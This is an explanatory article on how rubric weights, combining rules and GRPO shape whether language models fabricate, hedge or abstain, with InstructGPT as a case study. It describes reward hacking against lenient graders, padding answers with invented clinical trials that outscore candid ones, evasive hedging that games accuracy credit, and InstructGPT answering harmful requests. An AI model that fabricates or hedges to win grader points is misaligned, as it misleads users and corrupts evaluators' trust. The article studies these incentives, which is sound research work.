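# How grading rubrics that score truthfulness and responsiveness separately shape what language models learn

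## What a grading rubric is and how it becomes a training signal

A grading rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to mark an answer. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use rubrics both to train models and to test finished ones. Some criteria cover accuracy (whether the claims in an answer are true), and others cover responsiveness (whether the answer does what the user asked). Training needs a single number per answer, so a formula or a grader has to combine the two kinds of mark. The way it combines them affects whether a model learns to admit that it doesn't know something or to make something up.

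### Learning from graded answers

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an act of Congress and scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, known as post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

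Post-training usually starts with imitation of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which repeats a few steps. The model being trained, called the policy, writes one or more answers to a prompt. A grader, which may be a person or another model, scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These steps require a score for each answer but no correct answer to imitate, and they don't directly encourage qualities that the score leaves out.

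*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this loop that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. People cannot grade every answer in a long training run, so the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the contractors' preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 means a probability of about 73% and a difference of 2 means about 88%. The team then trained the policy to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

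In this set-up, contractors combine accuracy and responsiveness into one judgment before any score is computed. If they prefer an answer because it looks thorough, without checking its facts, the reward model learns to score thorough-looking answers highly, with no record of why contractors preferred them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite this opacity as one of the main reasons for using rubrics. With separate criteria, a developer can at least see which ones an answer met.

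### From checklist to reward

A rubric's rewards still depend on what its author thought to include. Lambert reprints a ten-criterion rubric for a prompt in which the user plays a museum curator and wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. The hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, with a description of its significance and its mysterious origins. The word "accurately" appears once, in a criterion about clear and well-organized writing, but no criterion requires the artifacts to be real, so a model that invented five good ones could score very well.

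*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this sort of prompt-specific checklist, until then mostly a testing tool, to train a model. For each prompt, a strong language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake). The model being trained writes 16 answers to the prompt, a grader scores them against the criteria, and the scores are used to update the model.

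The usual way to turn the marks into a reward is a weighted sum. For each criterion the grader records 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Then:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so meeting it lowers the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which gives the formula in this form, also limits the result to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and having it return a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves combining the criteria to the grader's judgement.

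The grader in recent work is usually also a language model, and it makes mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate graders with the majority vote of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had used as their grader, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 92% in both fields. In science, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused on 19.8% of criteria and refused credit that the panel gave on only 4.4%, so a policy trained against it will often be rewarded for criteria it has not met.

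### Three clinical trials

Suppose a user asks for three clinical trials that support a medical claim, and the model can accurately name only one. Here are four answers it might give.

The *padded list* gives the names, years and results of three trials, but two of them are invented. This is fabrication, a false claim stated as fact in an answer that otherwise looks responsive. Fabrication is one kind of what Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call "confident, plausible falsehoods" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An invented trial can look plausible because it can have a sample size and a journal, just as a real one does.

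The *candid answer* describes the one real trial and adds that the model knows of no others.

The *hedge* is a paragraph about how some studies may point in this direction, although results could vary and more research might help. It cites no trial. Hedging means qualifying a claim with words of doubt, whether or not the doubt matches the model's chance of error. Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

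In the *refusal*, the model says it cannot help with the request. This is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". In the candid answer, the model also abstains, but only about the two trials it lacks.

These four answers are easy to rank by responsiveness. The padded list ranks first because the user asked for three trials and got three. The candid answer is second, with one trial. The hedge is third because it is at least about the right subject, and the refusal is last.

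Accuracy is harder to score because two of the answers claim hardly anything. If the score is the share of claims that are true, the candid answer gets full marks and the padded list gets about a third. The hedge also gets full marks or close to it, because it says almost nothing that could be false. The refusal contains no claims, so its share is zero divided by zero, and the designer has to choose a score for it. If the score is instead the number of correct trials, the padded list and the candid answer get one each, and the hedge and the refusal get zero. Both are reasonable measures of accuracy, but only the first penalizes the padded list for inventing two trials, which is the behavior in question.

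The table below shows how the four answers score on a small made-up rubric. The rubric's weights stay within 1 to 5 for things an answer should contain and only −1 or −2 for pitfalls, the ranges set in a rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Padded list | Candid answer | Hedge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names three trials | 4 | yes | no | no | no |
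| Includes a real trial that supports the claim | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Discusses the user's claim | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reports what a trial found | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Names a trial that does not exist | −2 | yes | no | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The positive weights add up to 10. The padded list gets all ten points, loses two for its invented trials, and still scores higher than the candid answer. A penalty of 5 would have put the candid answer ahead. The padded list scores 0.8 only if the grader recognizes that the trials are invented; a grader that mistook them for real ones would give it 1.0. For this reason, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing the answer key into factual criteria, so that the grader can check claims against it instead of relying on memory. The paper also warns that partial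 credit can go to confidently wrong answers, as it does in the table.

### How GRPO uses the scores

A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. The policy should move toward an answer only if the answer beats what the policy normally produces, and an algorithm needs some estimate of "normally". Older methods trained another large model to supply it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which is now common in rubric training. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

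advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the four answers about clinical trials form one group, with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. The padded list gets an advantage of +1.26, the candid answer +0.63, the hedge −0.63 and the refusal −1.26. Real groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 8.

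So the first update favors both the padded list and the candid answer. As hedges and refusals become rare, though, a typical group might hold two padded lists and two candid answers, with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is now 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the padded lists get +1 and the candid answers get −1. The candid answer still earns 0.6 under the same rubric, but training now pushes the policy away from it. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a small gap in reward can produce as strong a push as a large one, once the rewards in a group are close together.

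In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so the sentence about the real trial and the sentences about the invented ones all get +1.26. The algorithm receives no information about which part of the answer the points were for. It also can reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled. If the policy never samples an answer in which the model admits to knowing of only one trial, GRPO can't reinforce that answer, however highly the rubric would have scored it.

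However, some differences between reward formulas disappear under GRPO. Mahmoud and colleagues define a variant of the weighted sum that also gives credit for each fault an answer avoids. For the rubric in the table, this raises the refusal's reward from 0 to 0.17, but it doesn't encourage refusal any more than the original formula does. The variant shifts and rescales all rewards for a prompt in the same way, and GRPO's subtraction and division undo both changes, so the four advantages stay exactly the same.

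### Training with a rubric and testing with one

Developers can use the same kind of rubric to test a model or to train it. Testing leaves the model unchanged, but in training every score changes it a little, so later answers adapt to the grader. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, had experts write 75 prompts for a public test and another 1,000 for training, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. A model passes a test task only if it meets every criterion, and the best model on their June 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on 40.4% of tasks. In training, by contrast, the reward is the fraction of criteria met, so an answer that meets 28 of 30 gets a higher reward than one that meets 15. An all-or-nothing reward would leave a weak model with almost no successes to learn from. Under the test's rule, all four answers about clinical trials would fail, including the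 padded list, because some of it is invented, and the candid answer, because it stops at one.

Tests influence training even when no test question enters the training data, because developers use test scores to choose which of a model's saved versions, or checkpoints, to keep. Ouyang and colleagues chose their imitation-trained model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, although by a standard measure of fit it had begun to overfit after the first of 16 passes through the data. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model on instruction-following prompts, and its average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. At the checkpoint they selected, scores had improved most on the criteria for style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some factual criteria.

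Which checkpoint scores best can depend on the evaluation, so choosing one by its training score can mean keeping a worse model. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader, that grader's scores peaked at or near the end of every run. But on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

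The same kind of selection happens across whole projects. Lambert describes how laboratories "hillclimb", adjusting data and methods to raise their results on a few chosen tests, and says that this closely links evaluation to training. Mehta and colleagues state that they used no outside benchmark to tune their training or pick a checkpoint, which suggests that readers would not take this for granted. If the test used to choose between models gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses will tend to beat an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, as long as some guesses are right. This kind of scoring is the norm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations behind several popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

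## How weights and combining rules decide when guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that graders who want fewer confident errors should give more weight to the accuracy of an answer's claims than to how comprehensive the answer is. This helps with some scoring formulas and makes no difference with others, depending largely on the score a model gets for not answering.

A model asked a factual question can either commit to an answer or reply "I don't know". Let p be the probability that its answer is right, a the weight on accuracy and b the weight on responsiveness. Any committed answer does what the user asked, so it scores b, plus a if it is right. The expected score for answering is therefore ap + b.

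### The credit for silence

"I don't know" contains no false claims, so a designer might reasonably give it full marks for accuracy and none for responsiveness. It then earns a. A model that maximizes its reward will answer when ap + b is greater than a, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − b/a

If accuracy weighs three times as much as responsiveness, the model answers when it is more than 67% sure. With equal weights it always answers, because the responsiveness points it gains by answering equal the most it could lose on accuracy.

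But a designer might just as reasonably decide that "I don't know" deserves no accuracy marks because it gets nothing right. A refusal then earns 0 while a wrong answer still earns b, so guessing always scores higher than refusing, however large a is. Dropping b to zero doesn't help either, since that leaves ordinary right-or-wrong grading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best response to such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with a reward that has the same property, giving −1 for both an error and "I don't know".

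If a model that doesn't answer still gets a share c of the accuracy marks, answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is above c − b/a. The table shows this cut-off.

| Accuracy weight ÷ responsiveness weight | Silence keeps full accuracy credit | Silence keeps half | Silence keeps none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always guesses | always guesses | always guesses |
| 2 | 50% | always guesses | always guesses |
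| 3 | 67% | 17% | always guesses |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | always guesses |

The credit a rubric gives for silence is easier to miss than its weights, because it often depends on how a criterion is worded. A refusal fails "Gives the correct year of the trial" but passes "Gives no incorrect dates". These criteria look similar, but when truthfulness has 10 times the weight of responsiveness, the first rewards a model for always guessing and the second for guessing only when it is more than 90% sure. The same choice arises in code, where the accuracy returned for an answer with no claims, 0 or 1, determines which column of the table applies.

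A pitfall criterion with a negative weight works like giving a refusal full credit for truthfulness, because a refusal avoids the deduction. But a single pitfall at the 2-point limit set by Gunjal and colleagues discourages guessing only when a wrong guess would earn less than 2 points for responsiveness.

### Products and gates

A stricter formula that gives wrong answers no points may still reward guessing. One such formula multiplies the accuracy and responsiveness scores, each running from 0 to 1, so a zero on either makes the total zero. Another takes their harmonic mean, 2 × accuracy × responsiveness ÷ (accuracy + responsiveness), which is also zero if either score is zero. A third, an accuracy gate, gives nothing to an answer that fails on accuracy and the responsiveness score to one that passes.

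All three give a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. They also give a refusal 0, because its responsiveness is zero and no accuracy score can offset that. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it refuses, so it should guess even when p is 1%.

By contrast, the weighted sum at a ratio of 3, with full truthfulness credit for refusals and a maximum of 1, gives a right answer a score of 1, a refusal 0.75 and a wrong answer 0.25. Switching to a product lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.25 but the refusal's by 0.75, so stricter combining does not by itself favor honesty. A designer who wants a product can fix this by giving a candid "I don't know" some responsiveness credit. If the refusal gets 0.4 for responsiveness and full marks for accuracy, the cut-off is 40% under both the product and the gate, and 57% under the harmonic mean.

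Gates do better than multiplying the scores when the model knows part of the answer. In the earlier example, a user wants three clinical trials and the model knows one. Accuracy is the share of named trials that are real, and responsiveness is the number named divided by the three requested. The candid answer names only the known trial and scores 1 for accuracy and 1/3 for responsiveness. A list that adds two invented trials scores 1/3 and 1, so the products are equal. If the two extra names have even a small chance of being real, the padded list has the higher expected product.

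Now suppose a gate requires every named trial to be real. A wrong guess then loses the 1/3 that the candid answer would have scored. If each extra name has an independent chance p of being real, an answer with one extra name has an expected score of 2p/3, which is higher than 1/3 only when p is above 50%. Adding a second extra name raises the expected score further only when p is above 67%. The gate deters guessing here because the model has points to lose, so it has no such effect on a question where the model knows nothing.

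### Penalties for errors

A more direct approach is to make a wrong answer worth less than silence. Give +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong one. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when:

p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 puts the cut-off at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, train models with this rule. Exam boards have used it too: *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a five-option multiple-choice test, a penalty of 1/4 puts the cut-off at 20%, exactly the success rate of a blind guess. That paper also runs the formula backwards, so that a designer who wants a cut-off of t charges t/(1 − t) for each error. (It prints 2 as the penalty for a 75% cut-off. The formula gives 3, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention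 Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out.)

If a refusal earns full credit for truthfulness, the weighted sum gives a + b for a right answer, a for a refusal and b for a wrong answer. Subtracting a from all three leaves b, 0 and b − a. Dividing by b gives 1, 0 and −(a/b − 1). Neither step changes which response is worth more, so the weighted sum has the same cut-off as an error penalty of L = a/b − 1. Values of 2, 3 and 10 for a/b correspond to penalties of 1, 2 and 9. If a/b is below 1, the penalty is negative, which makes it a bonus for wrong answers.

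Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use the same kind of shift to treat abstention as a sure payoff and answering as a gamble, and they trace the resulting rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to classify. For any three payoffs, the general form is:

cut-off = (silence − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong)

Published rules are more alike than they look. Moon tests one that gives "I don't know" partial credit equal to the cut-off. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) splits one point between the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Wei and colleagues score right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and try abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75%. Every row of the next table has a cut-off of 75%.

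| Rule | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a = 4, b = 1 and full credit for silence | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Error penalty, as in Mohamadi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Partial credit for abstaining, as in Moon | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Split point, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Fixed ±1 with an abstention reward, as in Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

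*TIAR* (2026) objects that the simplest version, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, fixes the cut-off at 50% however hard the questions are. It instead ties the abstention reward to the model's success rate on the question, so that abstaining earns +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. By the arithmetic above, this still leaves the cut-off at 50%, where abstaining and answering are both worth 0. The gap between their values gets wider on either side of the cut-off, so training should push harder toward the same decision.

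### Capping the error rate

A developer may find it easier to say "no more than 10% of the answers given may be wrong" than to pick a value of L. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the two approaches lead to the same kind of behavior, so a cap on errors sets L indirectly. To answer as many questions as possible under such a cap, a model has to answer those whose risk of error is below some threshold, decline those above it, and, if needed, toss a coin for those exactly at it.

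The cap can set a low L because it applies to the average error rate. Suppose a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of questions. If it answers whenever it is more than 80% sure, it will be right 90% of the time on average and just meet a 10% cap. That cut-off is equivalent to L = 4, whereas someone reading "10%" might have expected a cut-off of 90% and L = 9. Now add an equal number of questions that the model is certain to get right. These lower the average error rate, so the model can meet the same cap while answering anything it is more than about 44% sure of, which gives an L of roughly 0.8. A cap that looks strict can therefore allow a lot of guessing on hard questions if the question set is easy enough.

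Developers can automate the search for the penalty by raising it during training while the measured rate is above the cap and lowering it once the rate falls below. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) does this for harmful responses from models that take images as well as text. The same mechanism applies to guessing, though the paper doesn't study it. Under a 10% cap on harm, the penalty weight rose to 2.0 and then fell to about 1.4. A separate run with the weight fixed at 1.42 left harm at 12.0%, so reusing the final weight in a new run would have missed the cap.

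### When hedging pays

So far the model has had two options, but it can also answer with a qualification, such as "It may have been 1987". Suppose a grader is lenient toward a hedged claim that turns out to be wrong and lets it keep a share s of the accuracy credit. Suppose also that the hedge makes the answer a little less useful, so that it keeps a share r of the responsiveness credit. A hedged claim that is right keeps all its accuracy credit. Compared with a plain answer, hedging gains a(1 − p)s on average and loses b(1 − r), so it pays when:

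a(1 − p)s > b(1 − r)

With a = 3, b = 1, s = 0.5 and r = 0.8, a model that is right 70% of the time gains 0.45 points and loses 0.2 points per question by hedging every answer. If the model can choose question by question, it should hedge whenever it is less than 87% sure. The table compares the options, assuming a refusal gets full accuracy credit.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
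|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.75 | **3.0** |
| 60% | 2.8 | **3.2** | 3.0 |
| 90% | **3.7** | 3.65 | 3.0 |

Hedging lowers the confidence at which this model starts making claims from 67% to 47%. The model uses the same "may have been" for everything between 47% and 87%, so the user learns very little from the phrase about how likely the claim is to be true. Reducing the accuracy credit for correct hedged claims would narrow that range. With a quarter less credit, hedging would score better than a plain answer only below 58% confidence.

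Vaguer hedges score even higher. The hedge about clinical trials names none of them, so it could get full accuracy credit at any p. If the grader also gives it 0.3 for being on topic, it earns 3.3. That is always more than the 3.0 for an honest "I don't know", and more than a plain answer earns unless the model is at least 77% sure. This is evasive honesty, an answer that avoids falsehood by saying little of use. A designer who gives "I don't know" full accuracy credit to discourage fabrication can end up encouraging evasive answers, unless the rubric treats a vague answer as no more responsive than a refusal.

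### Graders, partial credit and training

These cut-offs assume that the grader is always right. Suppose it passes one wrong answer in five and never fails a right one. An answer with probability p of being correct is then marked right with probability 0.2 + 0.8p, so a nominal cut-off of 75% drops to 69%, and one of 50% drops to 38%. If the grader passes more than three-quarters of wrong answers, as is conceivable for obscure claims it can't check, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining under the 75% rule.

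Partial credit also lowers the cut-off for guessing. With a = 3, b = 1 and full credit for silence, the cut-off falls from 67% to 52% if a wrong answer keeps 30% of its accuracy marks for being close.

The model also needs some estimate of p, its chance of success. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate this chance. Stating the rule to an already trained model is no substitute for training on it, at least in the small open models that Moon tested. When the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain", raising the stated cut-off from 50% to 90% lowered the average abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

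Training does not reliably reach the optimum, either. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a penalty of 20, under which a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 95%, produced a model that abstained on every logic puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov's model, by contrast, kept answering grade-school math problems even though, at its starting accuracy, answering had a slightly lower expected score than abstaining. They also calculate that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can move the cut-off for answering. The model's chance of being correct, p, can also rise during training, so a payoff that favors abstaining at the start of a run may favor answering by the end.

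## InstructGPT: helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

The formulas above need a designer to choose weights for accuracy and responsiveness. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the default model on the company's developer platform in January 2022, learned from human rankings that carried no explicit weights. Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors written advice for cases where the more helpful answer was not the more truthful one. They advised those ranking answers for the reward model to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but advised those judging the finished models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

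### The instructions

Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first in testing because these were "what we really care about". Doing the same in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left for later. How readily a model should refuse depends on the application, so developers would probably want to adjust it after training. A model trained to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of the model, calls reliable refusal an open research problem. These reasons apply more to harmful requests than to factual errors. A model can correct a user's mistake without refusing, although it does have to decline in some form when it doesn't know the answer.

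The testing instructions define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. For instance, it should answer the question the user meant to ask and shouldn't ramble. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. It doesn't add invented details to a summary, and it corrects false premises. In the instructions' example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." A harmless answer doesn't injure people or damage property, institutions or the environment.

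When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness in testing, contractors usually had to rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They could favor the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that contractors ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

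In the earlier example of three clinical trials, this rule favors the candid answer over the padded list, because two invented trials are more than a slight lapse and the subject is medical. When helpfulness came first, a contractor could reasonably have ranked the padded list higher, especially without checking whether the trials exist.

### The exchange rate inside a ranking

Anyone who ranks answers by overall merit has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in responsiveness. A weighted sum fixes this trade-off through the ratio of its weights, but contractors who rank answers decide it case by case, perhaps differently each time, and record only the order of the answers.

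Suppose the padded list scores 1/3 for accuracy and 1 for responsiveness, and the candid answer scores 1 for accuracy and 1/3 for responsiveness. A contractor who gives accuracy more weight than responsiveness will prefer the candid answer, and one who gives it less will prefer the padded list. If three contractors weight accuracy at 0.5, 0.8 and 3 times responsiveness, two of them will prefer the padded list, even though a contractor with their average weighting, about 1.4, would prefer the candid answer. The reward model is trained only on their choices, not on the weightings. If it fits the two-to-one split exactly, it scores the padded list higher by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

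Reinforcement learning can then teach the model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the penalty for drifting from the starting model by only 0.02, which made it weak. In the basic version of their objective, the mathematically optimal policy would multiply the odds of the padded list over the candid answer by 2^50, about a quadrillion. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it still pushes the model toward the answer that two contractors preferred, and the third contractor's preference only weakens that push.

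The InstructGPT data don't show how much helpfulness the contractors would trade for truthfulness. Pairs of training contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but a disagreement could come from different priorities, different tastes in style or one person missing a made-up claim. To save money, the team collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so they usually couldn't see where contractors disagreed. They acknowledge that the average contractor's preference may be the wrong target when contractors disagree.

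Ties would have been especially informative, because a tie between a more helpful answer and a more truthful one shows where the gain in one quality just makes up for the loss in the other. The labeling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the team dropped them when training the reward model. Contractors also answered separate yes-or-no questions, including whether an answer failed to follow the instruction and whether it contained made-up information. The reward model learned only from the rankings, unlike some later reward models that score such qualities separately.

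### Invention rates and "I have no comment"

InstructGPT became more truthful than GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, even though its training put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each model made things up on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summaries, where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text. GPT-3 did so in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. Even when the instructions put truthfulness first, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 was a weak comparison, since it often failed to attempt the task. When the team gave it a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%.

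The training stages had different effects, however. OpenAI reports invention rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for a model trained only to imitate contractors' example answers, and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Training on human rankings therefore roughly doubled the imitation-trained model's rate. A helpfulness-first ranking could have this effect if contractors preferred fuller answers and missed some of the invented details. Length could also explain the increase, because an answer counts if it contains even one invented detail. Longer answers would therefore have a higher rate even with the same number of inventions per sentence.

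On TruthfulQA, 817 short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the models came in a different order. OpenAI reported scores of 22.4% for GPT-3, 20.6% for the imitation-trained model and 41.3% for InstructGPT, where higher is better. Training on the same rankings therefore went with more invention on one test and more truthfulness on another, which a single "truthfulness" score for InstructGPT would hide.

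Ouyang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain of the answer. The prompt included six example questions with answers, both with and without this instruction. The table shows their automatic scores for models with 175 billion parameters. The name InstructGPT refers to a version that continued to train on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which helped it keep its performance on standard tests.

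| Model | "No comment" instruction | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | no | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3 | yes | 56.2% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| Imitation only | no | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| Imitation only | yes | 14.8% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | no | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | yes | 5.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
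| InstructGPT | no | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| InstructGPT | yes | 39.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% |

Without the instruction, about a quarter of the imitation-trained model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with almost none after reinforcement learning. The version without pretraining text could still hold back when the prompt asked for it. The instruction cut its false answers from 24.5% to 5.6% and its true and informative ones from 75.2% to 58.8%. Under the earlier rule with an error penalty of L, adding the instruction is worthwhile if L is above about 0.87, so it is worthwhile for a developer who thinks an error is as bad as a right answer is good (L = 1).

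The same prompt raised InstructGPT's share of false answers from 28.8% to 39.0%. When the team gave it the instruction without the six examples, the share was 18.5%. The instruction therefore seems to be an unreliable substitute for training.

In 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton, who built TruthfulQA, reported that the automatic scoring models overestimated both the truthfulness and the informativeness of InstructGPT's answers (Hilton also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper). The answers were usually long and mentioned something concrete, which could make them look informative. They also contained many caveats, which were associated with true answers in the scoring models' training data. Some of the abstentions that seem to disappear after reinforcement learning may therefore have become vague answers that the scoring models counted as informative. Human raters found a smaller improvement in truthful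 and informative answers than the automatic scores showed, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

### Socks and pumpkins

Ouyang and colleagues also describe mistakes they noticed while using the largest InstructGPT model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer but that many theories existed. It said "some experts" believe that eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. This resembles the "It's not totally clear" reply that the testing instructions warned against.

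The InstructGPT paper suggests that the model accepts false premises because few training prompts contained them, so it had little chance to learn how to respond. This explanation doesn't involve the order of priorities. If contractors rarely saw such prompts, a truthfulness-first rule might not have helped much.

InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The answer listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material, then gave several possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The authors think the pumpkin would very likely explode. They attribute such hedging to their having told contractors to reward epistemic humility, which means honestly admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Contractors may have rewarded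 hedging in general, and the reward model then learned to do the same.

If that is right, an instruction meant to improve honesty made simple answers worse. A ranking gives no separate credit for justified doubt, so the reward model has to learn from examples when caution is appropriate, and words of doubt are much easier to detect than a mismatch between the doubt and the facts. Hedges can also be false. Evans and colleagues point out that "It is difficult to say definitively" is false if the factors that follow don't actually make the question difficult.

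Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection, in which people deliberately look for prompts that make a model fail, could greatly reduce both problems. They suspected these causes but did not test them. They do blame the helpfulness-first priority for a different failure, the model's willingness to answer harmful requests, such as one for shoplifting tips.

### The missing comparison and later explanations

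Directly testing the effect of putting helpfulness first would have required a second model. The team could have had contractors rank the same answers again with truthfulness first, trained another reward model on the new rankings, and repeated the reinforcement learning with everything else unchanged. They didn't do this, and they write that the exact effect of different instructions needs more study. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 measures the effect of all the post-training. Comparing it with the imitation-trained model measures only the effect of adding the ranking stage, but that combines the instruction to put helpfulness first with other influences, such as the contractors' tastes and oversights.

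Diogo Almeida, one of the paper's primary authors, now gives an account of ChatGPT that sits awkwardly with the pumpkin example. In a conference talk, Almeida (2026), in *Jev CEO*, argued that when a model doesn't know something, it can favor the answer most likely to please the user. Reward models can easily recognize visible doubt and penalize it, he said, so the policy has an incentive to sound confident. The session summary for Almeida's *What's Next After RLHF?* traces this to human raters who prefer confident, fluent and agreeable answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.)

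In 2022 Almeida and his co-authors had suspected their contractors of rewarding too much hedging. Both accounts could be true, because ChatGPT was a later model and a change in instructions or raters can turn a reward for doubt into a penalty. But Almeida presented no measurements separating the raters' effect from other causes. He also runs TypeSafe AI, a company that sells an alternative to RLHF-trained chat models. According to the conference's write-up of his talk, preference training does not necessarily lead a model to make up more information, since InstructGPT made up less than GPT-3.

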